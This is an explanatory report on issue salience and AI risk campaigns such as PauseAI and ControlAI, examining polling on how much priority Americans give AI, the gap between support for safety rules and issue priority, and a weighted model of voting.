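# Issue Salience and AI Risk Campaigns: Does Low Public Priority Hold Back Action?

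## What issue salience is, and what AI risk campaigns claim about it

Issue salience is how much an issue affects which party people trust, whom they vote for and what they write to a representative about. It is separate from which side they take on the issue. Most people will give a pollster an opinion on almost any issue, but they vote on only two or three.

Far more Americans support AI safety standards than name AI as a top problem. In a national poll of September 2026, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But when Gallup asks Americans to name the country's main problem in their own words, only about 1% mention advancing technology, the nearest category to AI in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. More people choose AI when they are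 given a list of issues, and the share is rising. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 21% ranked it among their top five issues in October, three times the share ten months earlier, while 61% ranked inflation and the cost of living among theirs.

The support–priority gap is the difference between the share of people who back a policy when asked and the share who rank its issue among their main concerns. AI risk campaigns are groups that seek public or political action against catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. Several of them use the gap to explain why governments do little. They say few voters would punish a government for inaction, and the remedy is to make AI matter more to people who already agree. Other campaigners, sometimes on the same web page, attribute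 the inaction to ignorance, disbelief among officials, or the race between companies and countries. These explanations call for different remedies, and only some of them involve salience.

### Salience, position, strength of feeling and awareness

Suppose a town council proposes to close the high street to cars, and five residents will vote in the next council election. A student has never heard of the plan. A nurse supports it and tells a pollster so, but votes on the state of the schools. A retired teacher strongly opposes it, but she votes on the schools too. A van driver is only mildly opposed, because he thinks the closure would add ten minutes to his day, but he reads the council minutes, goes to the meetings and chooses his councillor on this issue alone. A café owner who supports the plan does the same.

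The student is unaware of the plan, so she has nothing to weigh. The nurse has a position, which is the side a person takes, but gives it no weight. The teacher has strong feelings but low salience, while the driver has weak feelings but high salience, and people most often confuse these two cases. The café owner has the same salience as the driver but the opposite position. A poll of the five would show two in favour, two against and one "don't know". But only the driver and the café owner will base their votes on the high street, and those votes cancel out. These two are the plan's issue public, the minority who care about an issue enough to follow it, act on it or vote by it.

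The salience of an issue affects how much it counts in a voter's choice of candidate. Political scientists often model this by supposing that a voter rates how well each candidate matches her views on each issue, multiplies each rating by the weight she gives the issue, and adds up the results. If a voter gives the cost of living a weight of 0.95 and AI a weight of 0.05, a candidate who agrees with her only on AI scores 0.05, and one who agrees with her only on the cost of living scores 0.95. She votes for the second candidate even though she dislikes that candidate's AI policy. Further persuasion about AI policy won't change her vote, because she is already persuaded. Her vote changes only if the weight she gives AI rises above one half. The weights in the model add up to one, so she can give AI more weight only by giving another issue less.

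The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider made that last point before the model existed, in *The Semisovereign People* (1960). He argued that a country always has more potential conflicts than it can pursue at once. Each conflict divides people differently, so the dominant one determines who allies with whom, and often who wins. Schattschneider called this the displacement of conflicts. His main case was the 1890s, when poor farmers in the South and West were combining against business interests. Southern conservatives revived the hatreds of the Civil War and of race, which displaced the economic conflict without anyone having to win the argument about it. A politician can therefore defeat a popular proposal by shifting attention to a different conflict.

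Three years later, Bernard Cohen wrote in *The Press and Foreign Policy* that the press often fails at telling people what to think, but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Researchers later used the term "agenda setting" for the way news coverage and political leaders affect which issues people think are important.

Cohen's remark is encouraging for anyone with a popular but neglected cause. People can give an issue more weight without changing their opinion about it, and that may be all the cause needs. But Schattschneider's point suggests why this is hard to achieve. Advocates of every other cause want the same attention, and some powerful people prefer that it stay where it is.

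### What the campaigns say is in the way

PauseAI, a network of volunteer groups that began in 2023, wants a global halt to the development of the most capable AI systems until people know how to build them safely and under democratic control. In its *Theory of Change*, PauseAI argues that enough experts are worried and most of the public already wants AI to slow down, so a lack of expert concern or public support doesn't explain why there is no pause.

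It then gives three reasons of its own. The first is race dynamics. Companies want to be first because the best model can command a far higher price than its rivals, and governments want to be first because a country that leads gains economic and strategic power. The second is lack of urgency, since people underestimate the pace of AI progress, and experts have repeatedly done so too. The third is human psychology, which makes it hard to grasp how bad things could get.

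None of these is quite the claim that voters give AI too little weight. Psychology comes closest, because people rarely vote on a danger they acknowledge but do not feel. Lack of urgency is a mistaken belief about timing, but it has the same effect, because few people rank a problem highly if they expect it in thirty years. Race dynamics have little to do with salience. PauseAI concedes that politicians who understood the risks might still refuse to slow development in their own country because of the benefits. A government in that position may be paying AI a great deal of attention and still decide that it would lose too much by stopping.

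When discussing lobbying, PauseAI instead says the core issue is "a lack of information and a lack of emotional internalization" among politicians. It says a treaty requires public awareness, then public support, and finally a feeling of responsibility among politicians. That list includes awareness and position but not salience, unless politicians are meant to feel responsible because voters insist. PauseAI also describes a route to a pause that could work without mass opinion. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used to train advanced AI, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines from ASML. PauseAI reasons that if any one of the three stopped, the whole industry would have to pause, so campaigners could lobby those companies or the few governments with power over them.

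PauseAI's organisers make the salience claim more plainly when they describe their own job. The British chapter wants to turn loose public concern into a focused political force and keep up the pressure long enough to outlast industry lobbying. The reasoning is that a legislator can find a briefing on AI convincing and still do nothing, because acting is politically risky and no constituent has ever raised the subject. If a few hundred constituents write, turn up and remember what she did, acting on the same briefing becomes a risk she can take. This claim is about an issue public, so it could be true even if AI stayed at 1% in Gallup's question for years.

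ControlAI, founded in 2023 and active mainly in Britain, the United States and Canada, seeks an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it defines as systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Its *The Direct Institutional Plan* sets out two steps. The first is to design policies that target superintelligence and the technologies leading to it. The second is to inform every relevant person in the democratic process, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists, and convince them to take a stance.

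The method is based on the view that hardly anyone has heard the case. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, name basic awareness as the primary bottleneck. They report that most people find it intuitive that building something far more powerful than humans, which nobody understands or can predict, is extremely dangerous, and that a single honest conversation is often enough to win a lawmaker's support. They say that many people who worry about AI are plainly wrong to assume that the public would dismiss talk of extinction and that advocates must raise it indirectly. They blame the experts for saying alarming things at private parties and softening them in public. If they are right, persuading people is easier than reaching them or getting them to act.

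Salience requires awareness, but awareness is far from enough. Someone can learn that leading scientists fear extinction from AI, believe it, and still vote on the price of petrol. Miotti and colleagues allow for this. They expect a person to need seven to ten exposures to a message to remember it, and they hope that dozens more will make her slightly more likely to raise the subject unprompted or change her vote. They say no academic research supports the second expectation. They also list getting the issue into the ten most salient in the United States and in two or three other major countries as one of the barriers to clear before a ban. ControlAI's theory therefore does include a claim about salience, but at a later stage than the word "bottleneck" suggests.

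ControlAI's measures of progress show the same ordering. It counts lawmakers who sign its campaign statement, which records their position. It also counts speeches, articles and interviews in which a lawmaker refers to extinction risk or to preventing superintelligence after a ControlAI briefing. This second count is closer to measuring salience, since a lawmaker who gives a speech could have spent that time on something else.

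Its plans for the public aim at an issue public more than at the average voter. With a budget of $50 million a year, Miotti and colleagues think they could build a base of two million supporters in the United States within a year. About 2% of their current subscribers act on an appeal to contact lawmakers. At that rate, two million supporters would send about 40,000 messages per appeal, or roughly 90 to each member of the House of Representatives if spread evenly. A congressional office would notice that many messages, but the new supporters might not show up in Gallup's polling. Two million people are less than 1% of American adults, so even if all of them named AI as the country's main problem, the national figure would rise by less than a point.

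Advocates who work mostly with ministries and international bodies tend to blame the officials. In their experience, the decision-makers, perhaps a few hundred people, have either never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI or have heard the argument and dismissed it as science fiction or marketing. These officials may be very busy with other AI issues, such as deepfakes, bias, child safety and cyberattacks, so AI in general has high salience for them while loss of control has almost none. The same distinction applies to voters. Quinnipiac University found that more of them worry about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing it (33%). A rise in the salience of AI in general could therefore leave the campaigns' own concern near the bottom of the list.

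### Four diagnoses and one chain

| Diagnosis | What holds back action | What should happen if it is right | Is it about salience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low priority | Voters agree, but do not vote, write or organise on the issue | Politicians who already know of the risk act once a constituency appears | Yes |
| Ignorance | The public and lawmakers have not heard the case | People who hear it act without much further pressure | Only if hearing it also changes what they rank first |
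| Elite disbelief | Officials do not think the danger real or near | Public concern rises and officials answer it with measures against other harms | Among officials, yes; among voters, no |
| Competition | Companies and states expect to lose by stopping alone | One country's voters demand a halt and its government still waits for its rivals | No |

All four can be true together, which is a problem for anyone who calls one of them the bottleneck. A binding constraint is the obstacle whose removal, with all else unchanged, would change the outcome. If low priority and international competition are each enough to prevent a treaty, neither alone is binding in this sense, and a campaign could succeed completely in raising salience and still get no treaty. The campaign would have done something necessary, but that is a weaker claim than donors and volunteers usually hear, and the value of the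 work would depend on whether somebody else removes the other obstacle.

The case for working on salience depends on three further claims: that campaigning raises the salience of AI risk, that politicians respond to the rise, and that the policy they then adopt reduces the risk. ControlAI is unusual in having estimated the odds of something like the whole sequence. Miotti and colleagues put their chance of winning a ban at about 10% with a budget of $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million, though they say these figures come mostly from gut feeling. They name six major barriers. The first three are organisational: keeping a good culture while growing fast, getting advertising at the expected cost, and continuing to raise money. The other three are reaching top-ten salience, keeping government action tied to the right understanding of the danger, and securing an international ban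 that major powers either join or cannot defy. If the six were equally hard, a 10% overall chance would mean roughly a 68% chance of clearing each one given the ones before, which is generous for making superintelligence a top-ten issue in three or four large countries.

The first of the three claims, that campaigning raises salience, depends partly on money. ControlAI estimates that $16 million of advertising would buy between 700 million and 5.3 billion views, enough for every American adult to see a message about three times, or for a tenth of adults to see it about thirty times. Public statements can attract free publicity, but Miotti and colleagues observe that they produce a spike of coverage and no sustained attention. The best known is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, in which leading scientists and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.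 It is an empirical question whether steady advertising does better, or whether issues gain salience mainly through events that no campaign controls.

At its second claim, ControlAI's list of barriers goes straight from public salience to the quality of what "governments championing the ban" do, omitting the step at which a government decides to champion one. The omission follows from a belief that a campaign against AI extinction risk has almost no natural opponents. Abortion campaigns in the United States cost about $400 million in 2024 because each side had to outspend the other, whereas Miotti and colleagues think almost no one wants to die from superintelligence. PauseAI's account of race dynamics suggests that there would be opposition, and PauseAI seems to be right. People who all want to survive can still disagree about how likely the danger is, and those who think it unlikely stand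 to lose a great deal from a ban. Miotti and colleagues themselves say that a ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages and that holdout countries may need expensive inducements.

ControlAI is more cautious than most about the third claim, that the resulting policy reduces the risk. Miotti and colleagues describe environmentalism as a movement that is enormously salient but still struggles to get good policies, partly because it lacks focus. They therefore insist that people learn about extinction specifically, arguing that a vague dislike of AI leads to half-measures and can do harm. High salience gives a government a reason to be seen doing something about AI, and a law against deepfakes would satisfy many of the voters who had recently made AI a higher priority.

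## How salience is measured, and how AI scores

Whether AI is a low priority depends a good deal on how pollsters ask. In American polls from the autumn of 2026, the share of people who treated AI, or the data centres that run it, as an important political issue ranged from 1% to over half. The questions differed mainly in how many other issues people had to pass over to pick AI.

### Gallup's open question

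The best-known measure of salience is the most-important-problem question, which is the source of Gallup's 1% for technology. Gallup has asked it since the 1930s and now does so every month. Interviewers ask, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and offer no list of answers. In the July 2026 round, reported in Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), interviewers asked 1,200 adults by phone. People could give more than one answer, but the answers added up to only 133% of the sample, so at least two in three people gave just one.

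Gallup then sorts the answers into nearly fifty categories and publishes the share of adults who mentioned each. Because the question's wording stays the same, anyone can follow an issue over decades. For example, the share naming any economic problem reached 86% in February 2009 and fell to 9% in July 2020.

How answers are sorted into categories can change which problem ranks first. In Gallup's September 2026 table, the largest single category was the government and poor leadership, at 30%, and the largest economic category was the cost of living, at 13%. But all the economic categories together came to 31%, which puts the economy ahead of the government.

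AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, provides a clearer example. For its survey *2026* (2025), pollsters asked 1,146 adults in December 2025 to list up to five problems they wanted the government to work on. Software sorted the answers and a person checked them. Over a year, mentions of inflation fell from 29% to 17%, while mentions of personal finances and the cost of living rose from 8% to 18%. Many people had probably kept the same worry but described it differently, so the fall in mentions of inflation probably overstates any drop in concern about prices.

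AI did not make the ten most common answers in that poll, although people had five chances to mention it. The tenth was taxes, at 13%. Some pollsters have no category for AI. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) sorted answers about the most important political issue into ten categories, including one for Jeffrey Epstein. Any mention of AI presumably went into "other", which got 6%.

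Gallup's nearest category to AI is "Advancement of computers/technology", which stood at 1% in August, September and October 2026. It could include a parent who is fed up with smartphones, and it could miss a worker who says that AI is taking people's jobs, since Gallup may count that answer under unemployment. The second error can't be very large, because unemployment was also at only 1% in September and October. Even if every answer in both categories was about AI, the total would be less than 3% after allowing for rounding. A few more answers about AI might be counted in other categories, for instance those from people who blame the government for ignoring it, but the published table would not show them.

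### Importance, problems and competition

In *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2005), the American political scientist Christopher Wlezien argued that the question mixes how important an issue is to people with how much of a problem it is at the moment. Someone who cares most about the economy might still name crime because the economy is doing well.

Gallup's figures fit this objection. In February 2009, during the financial crisis, 69% of Americans rated economic conditions as poor and 86% named an economic problem. In February 2020, just before the pandemic shutdowns, only 9% rated conditions as poor and 11% named an economic problem. The drop probably happened because fewer people saw the economy as a problem, not because prosperity had become an eighth as important to them.

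Replacing the word "problem" with "issue" doesn't seem to help much. Will Jennings and Wlezien compared the two wordings in British polls in 2011 and found that people gave much the same answers to both.

Wlezien's objection applies especially to AI risk, because the campaigns warn of a catastrophe that has not happened, whereas Gallup asks about problems facing the country today. A voter who thinks losing control of AI is the greatest danger of the next ten years could honestly answer "prices". So a low score is weak evidence about how much weight people would give AI when choosing a candidate, and better evidence that AI is not the first thing they think of when considering the state of the country.

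The question also makes issues compete for few mentions. Jian-Hua Zhu, a communication researcher, described public attention as a zero-sum game in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992), which tracked how the Gulf War, the recession and the federal budget deficit displaced one another. Gallup lets people name several problems, but since most name only one, an issue usually gains mentions when another loses them.

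The pandemic shows how misleading this can be. Between February and July 2020, the share of Americans who rated the economy as poor rose from 9% to 33%, while the share who named an economic problem fell from 11% to 9%. People were talking instead about the virus and, after the murder of George Floyd, about race and policing. Similarly, if a war or a political crisis fills the news, AI's score could fall even as people grow more worried about it.

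### How much a score of 1% can show

A rise in Gallup's figure from 1% to 2% would not be enough for a campaigner to claim that concern about AI has doubled, because the difference could be sampling error.

If 1% of people give an answer in one poll of 1,000 and 2% give it in the next, the rise is slightly too small to be treated as more than chance by the usual convention. The standard error of a poll result, which is the typical size of the error from asking a sample instead of everyone, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving the answer and n is the number of people asked. This is about 0.3 percentage points for the first poll and 0.44 for the second. The standard error of the change between them is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 0.54 points. The convention requires a change of 1.96 times its standard error, which here is 1.06 points, and the rise was one point.

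Real polls are less precise than this. Pollsters reach too many people of some kinds and too few of others, and correcting for this by weighting the answers adds error. Gallup gives a margin of plus or minus 4 points for its 1,200 interviews, while the simple formula would give 2.8. If the margin for the technology category grows by the same proportion, the category would have to move by about 1.4 points between two monthly polls for the change to be distinguishable from chance. Rounding also adds uncertainty, since a published 1% could mean anywhere from 6 to 17 of the 1,200 people.

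A larger sample would solve the problem. With Gallup's method, a pollster would need about 4,600 interviews before a true rise from 1% to 2%, and another 4,600 after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Gallup takes about four months to carry out 4,600 interviews, so its series can show a doubling between one four-month period and another, but not between September and October.

The percentages so far are too small to show whether AI's salience is rising. In the series that Gallup (2026) published in May, the technology category was at 1% in December 2025 and April 2026, and below half a percent in the other five months since November. It was below half a percent again in June and July, before the three consecutive months at 1%. Those months may be the start of a rise, or they may reflect a move from 0.4% to 0.6% that rounding makes look larger.

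### Lists, ratings and exit polls

Most pollsters avoid having to sort answers by offering a list. The list reminds people of issues they would not have thought of, and the effect can be large. In an experiment published in *Science* in 1987, Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked one group of Americans an open question about the most important problem. Only about 2% named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legal abortion or pollution. A second group was offered those four problems, with the option of naming a different one, and about 60% picked one of the four.

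The list in that experiment deliberately left out the problems that people usually name. When a list includes them, AI does hardly any better than in Gallup's open question. The *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a poll of 1,012 likely voters by Echelon Insights for the news company Puck, offered sixteen issues. AI was the first choice of 1% and the second choice of 3%, while the cost of living was the first choice of 29% and the second choice of 17%. In an October NBC News poll, 3% chose "AI data centers" as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

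Other pollsters publish a ranking. In *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, Blue Rose Research, a firm whose work includes testing messages for Democrats, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in early 2026. AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. But a rank can exaggerate a small change, because issues near the bottom have very similar scores. In Puck's poll, AI was one of seven issues tied at 1% as people's first choice. One more point would have put it ahead of the other six, but still 27 points behind the cost of living.

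AI scores higher when people can choose more issues. Navigator Research's 21% came from a question that let people pick five. That figure rose about 14 points in ten months, far more than sampling error would explain in a poll of ordinary size. This kind of question is well suited to tracking AI's salience from month to month because it can count people for whom AI has moved from eighth place to fourth, whereas Gallup's question mostly counts those who put it first.

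Scores rise again when people can rate every issue separately, because they can call AI important without dropping another issue. In an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults in October 2026, 35% said AI was among the most important issues in their vote, as reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Far more said the same of the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the Iran war (64%). The five shares, including AI's, add up to 337%, so the average person placed more than three of these five issues among the most important.

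Gallup's ratings for the midterm elections also make issues look more important than its open question does. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, health care and the Iran war ranked highest. EconoTimes reported that 30% of registered voters rated data-centre construction extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for Iran. In the same month, only 1% named technology in answer to Gallup's open question. The share who rated data centres extremely important was about two thirds of the share for Iran, but in September's open question the war in the Middle East had seven times as many mentions as all technology issues combined.

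Democracy shows the same pattern as AI. Clear majorities of both Republican and Democratic voters told Pew Research Center that the future of democracy was very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). But 13% chose the state of democracy as the biggest issue in Puck's poll, and only 3% mentioned elections or democracy to Gallup in September.

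The highest figure for any AI-related issue comes from exit polls in the November 2026 midterms. More than half of voters counted AI data centres as a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which added that data centres were not the most crucial issue. Reason reported that a majority in the exit poll called data centres either crucial or a major factor. Commentators had cited NBC's 3% to play the issue down, but Reason argued that even 3% was a sign of its growing importance, since nobody would have named data centres as the top issue in 2024.

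NBC's 3% and the exit-poll majority are compatible, because a voter can have one top issue and several major factors. The exit poll doesn't show whether data centres changed anyone's vote. CBS News found that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed one, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Many of them may have counted the issue as a factor because they had thought about it, but voted out of party loyalty.

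An issue can matter to voters without changing the result of an election. In the weighted model of voting, an issue helps one candidate only if the voter thinks that candidate is better on it. If both candidates oppose data centres, both get the same credit, however much weight the voter gives the subject. Reason offers this explanation for why Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. The explanation is reasonable, but the same pattern would appear if the issue were less salient, or if struggling candidates tended to try fashionable subjects.

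On the same day, voters decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres, and the side opposed to data centres won all but two. The results are striking evidence of voters' position but weaker evidence of salience, because everyone who turned out to vote on Congress only had to mark a measure on the same ballot.

The table sets out the scores, with a more prominent issue from the same question for comparison.

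| How people answered | What they were judging | Share | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In their own words, September 2026 | Computers and technology | 1% | Government and poor leadership, 30% | Gallup |
| One choice from sixteen, June 2026 | AI | 1% | Cost of living, 29% | Puck |
| First or second choice from sixteen, June 2026 | AI | 4% | Cost of living, 46% | Puck |
| One top issue, October 2026 | AI data centres | 3% | Cost of living, the most common choice | Reason, on NBC News |
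| Up to five choices, October 2026 | AI | 21% | Inflation and cost of living, 61% | Navigator Research |
| Rating each issue "extremely important", October 2026 | Data-centre construction | 30% | Iran, 47% | EconoTimes, on Gallup |
| Judging each issue separately, October 2026 | AI | 35% | Economy, 85% | EconoTimes, on AP-NORC |
| Saying what was a major factor, November 2026 | AI data centres | Over half | None published alongside it | CBS News |

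The size of the support–priority gap depends on how priority is measured. If 86% of adults support independent safety standards for AI, as Quinnipiac University found, the gap is 85 points by Gallup's open question and 51 points by AP-NORC's ratings. The larger number is more striking, but it is partly due to the format, since almost no issue scores well on an open question. A fair description of the gap includes the question used to measure priority and the score of at least one other issue for comparison.

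Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. The Seismic Foundation, a group that works on public awareness of AI, surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in 2025. AI ranked low among their worries, although many expected it to worsen the problems that ranked higher. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) covers 107 countries but sorts the answers into only 12 broad categories. The categories show that Americans were unusual in naming politics first, as Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reported, but they are too broad to identify an issue that one person in a hundred mentions.

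### Data centres, jobs and catastrophic risk

These polls count three different subjects as one. Someone who thinks a data centre will raise her electricity bill, someone who expects AI to take his job and someone who fears human extinction might all choose "AI" from a list. The campaigns need to know how many people are in the last group.

Data centres have the highest salience of the three, and most of the concern about them has little to do with what AI might become. Voters' main worry is that data centres will push up electricity prices, according to Reason. In Puck's poll, 78% thought data centres put too much strain on the local power grid, and 74% thought they used too much local water. In the same poll, 53% opposed having a data centre in their community even if it was for ordinary digital services such as online searches and streaming, and 62% opposed one for AI.

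Data centres have also become a prominent issue very quickly. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the public was evenly divided about them in a Heatmap poll as recently as September 2025. AI risk campaigners may be able to use this anger, since limiting data centres would also limit the computing power available for training. But a law that makes technology companies pay for their own electricity could satisfy a voter whose concern is her bill. The exit poll would count AI data centres as a major factor for her, although she might never have heard of loss of control.

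Worry about AI taking jobs is harder to measure because it fits two entries on Puck's list, "jobs and the economy" and AI. A voter who fears losing her job to AI had to choose between them. "Jobs and the economy" got 10% and AI got 1%, so if even a modest share of those who chose the former were thinking of AI, they could outnumber everyone who chose AI itself.

Polls that ask directly about AI and jobs find very high levels of concern. In March 2026 Blue Rose Research found that 79% of Americans were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI, and 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI in the next year. Yet only 52% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in that time for any reason. Losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job, so concern about it should not be more common than concern about job loss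 in general. The likeliest explanation is that mentioning AI gives people a vivid cause to think about, which makes them more willing to say they are concerned. Such answers show how people react to a question about AI, but they are weak evidence of what people will be thinking about on election day.

There is no proper measure of the salience of catastrophic AI risk. None of the polls in the table offered loss of control or human extinction as an option. The open question gives only a rough upper limit. If about 1% of Americans mention technology of any kind, the share who mention losing control of AI cannot be much above that, apart from any answers that Gallup files elsewhere. Questions about beliefs don't measure salience either. Blue Rose Research found that 69% thought AI would be mostly harmful if it became more intelligent than humans, but a person can hold that opinion for years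 without acting on it.

A campaign could fill the gap cheaply by giving half of a large sample a list of issues that includes "artificial intelligence" and the other half the same list with "losing control of advanced AI" in its place. If the second version scored much lower, the campaign would know that most of the growing concern is about other AI issues. It would have to keep the rest of the list unchanged in later rounds, which pollsters often don't do. Echelon Insights listed 15 issues in its *January 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) and 16 in June, which makes small changes between the two hard to interpret.

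### Which measure suits which claim

Gallup's open question is the right evidence for a campaign's claim that AI is nowhere near the centre of national politics, and it supports that claim. It would also be the best sign that this had changed. If AI reached 10%, it would be level with immigration in September 2026, and the question's wording could not explain a result that high.

Testing the claim that people have hardly heard of AI requires a question about awareness, not priorities. In a poll of registered voters in June 2026, Narrative Strategies (2026) found that 48% had recently seen, read or heard a lot about AI, and another 36% had heard something. Only 36% had heard a lot about health care costs and access, yet health care ranks far above AI in every ranking that includes both. People rank health care highly because they pay for it and depend on it, and they don't need news coverage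 to remind them. The poll didn't measure how many people have heard the argument about extinction, which is what ControlAI means by awareness, so it doesn't refute ControlAI's diagnosis. It does show that an issue can get heavy news coverage and still rank near the bottom of people's priorities.

Testing whether a campaign is raising salience requires a question that can detect a modest change. Navigator's five choices are a good compromise, because people still have to leave most issues out. Importance ratings change more easily, but general alarm can raise them all at once. None of these figures is reliable evidence of a campaign's effect without a comparison between places or people it reached and similar ones it didn't, since AI was in the news for many other reasons in 2026.

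National percentages are least useful for finding an issue public. If 2% of voters chose candidates by their policy on AI, they could decide a close race, but a poll of 1,000 people would include only about twenty of them. The 30% who call data-centre construction extremely important are not an equivalent group, because most of them probably say the same of several other issues. Behaviour is better evidence, because writing to representatives, attending meetings, donating and volunteering all take time or money that people could have spent on something else. PauseAI's British organisers are looking for a few hundred constituents in a given place, so counting them directly would be more useful than waiting for a Gallup poll.

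Claims about votes are the hardest to establish. An exit poll records what voters think influenced them, and people are not very good at judging this. More convincing evidence would come from comparing similar districts where the candidates did and did not differ over AI, or from experiments in which researchers randomly vary a fictional candidate's policies and see which change people's choices.

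Politicians act on their own impression of what voters care about, which may be out of date. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey, senior congressional staff named the three issues they expected to matter most to voters in the midterms. Among them, 93% named inflation and the cost of living, and 6% named AI or data centres. In the November exit poll, more than half of voters called data centres a major factor. The staff may not have been far wrong, because they were naming only the top three issues. But the exit poll now gives them reason to think that the subject matters to voters, however pollsters measure it.

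## Why people support a policy without giving it priority

Even voters who expect AI to end humanity rarely make it a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a national poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted by The Argument, an American online magazine, between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

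So about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and listed AI. That means about 7% of those who thought extinction likely listed AI, compared with 5% or 6% of other voters. These figures are rough because of rounding, but people who expected AI to kill everyone seem to have been hardly more likely than other voters to give it priority.

This counts against ControlAI's view that a lack of basic awareness is the main obstacle. ControlAI could reply that few of these voters have heard the full argument, and that some chose "likely" without much thought.

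### How the gap arises

People can agree with a proposal in a survey without having to pay for it, defend it to a colleague or give up another policy to get it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and most also said it of limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. Respondents could support all of these aims without choosing between them, as a government may well have to do.

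Some survey answers don't reflect an opinion. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. When interviewers asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many people changed sides from one interview to the next, in no particular direction. Converse concluded that a small group had a stable opinion on it and that the rest answered more or less at random.

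Random answers can look like steady public support. Suppose 200 people out of 1,000 firmly support a law, and the other 800 toss a coin to answer each poll. Each poll will show about 600 people in favor, or 60%. But about 400 people will change their answer from one poll to the next, and only about a third of those who say yes have an opinion.

Zaller and Feldman (1992) offered a less bleak explanation in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. They assume that most people have conflicting thoughts about most issues and answer survey questions based on whichever thoughts come to mind first. Americans have conflicting thoughts about regulating AI. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, cite surveys from 2023 in which 82% of American voters said technology executives cannot be trusted to regulate their own industry,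 while 63% of the public said government regulators don't understand new technologies well enough to regulate them. On Zaller and Feldman's account, people will support rules more when a question makes them think of reckless companies than when it makes them think of bureaucrats.

People also give more weight to harm they expect to suffer themselves. Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain research, lists personal experience and personal stake among the main reasons people prioritise an issue. In a British survey from May 2023 that Dreksler and colleagues cite, 64% of adults expected AI and robotics to destroy more jobs than they created, but only 14% were worried about their own current job. Jain thinks the danger from AI will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. In The Argument's polling, voters opposed banning automation in most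 of the industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI.

Worry about AI is also fairly mild, so other concerns can easily take priority. In early 2025 Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises charities and their funders, surveyed about 5,600 American adults. On average they agreed that AI poses significant danger (1.2 on a scale from −3 to +3), but 56% said they worried about its effects only a little or not at all.

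Two years earlier, the same group asked people why they would not put AI risk on a par with other dangers. It showed a sample of Americans the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, and 31% disagreed. Of those, 36% wrote that other problems were more important, 23% that AI would not cause extinction, and 22% that it was not a threat yet. Younger people were more likely than older people to point to other problems (43% against 28%), and often named climate change.

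The statement may have invited this objection, since it ranked AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some people who rejected the ranking might still have wanted the government to act. The objectors made up only about 11% of the whole sample (36% of 31%). Some of them answered "not yet", which was easier to say in 2023 than after September 2026, when the leaders of several AI companies called for a slowdown themselves. The view that other problems matter more has probably lasted better, because it doesn't depend on what AI can do.

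### The weighted voting model

Otto Davis, Melvin Hinich and Peter Ordeshook set out the standard mathematical version of the weighted voting model in 1970. It treats every policy as a point on a scale, and a voter scores candidate c as follows:

score of c = −Σ wᵢ (vᵢ − cᵢ)²

Here vᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, cᵢ is the candidate's position, and wᵢ is the weight the voter gives the issue. The sum covers every issue. A candidate who agrees with the voter on everything scores zero, and each disagreement lowers the score. Because the distance is squared, doubling a disagreement quadruples its effect on the score.

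Suppose a voter cares about only two issues, AI and living costs, and the two weights add up to one. Candidate A agrees with her on AI but is 1 unit away on living costs. Candidate B agrees with her on living costs but is 2 units away on AI. If AI's weight is w, then A scores −(1 − w) × 1² and B scores −w × 2². She votes for A if 4w > 1 − w, or w > 0.2.

The threshold depends on how far apart the candidates are. If B were only 1 unit away on AI, she would choose A only if AI's weight exceeded 0.5. If B were 3 units away, a weight just above 0.1 would be enough. If B adopted her position on AI, she would vote for B unless she cared only about AI. A campaign can therefore win her vote for A by raising the weight she gives AI or by drawing attention to a real difference between the candidates.

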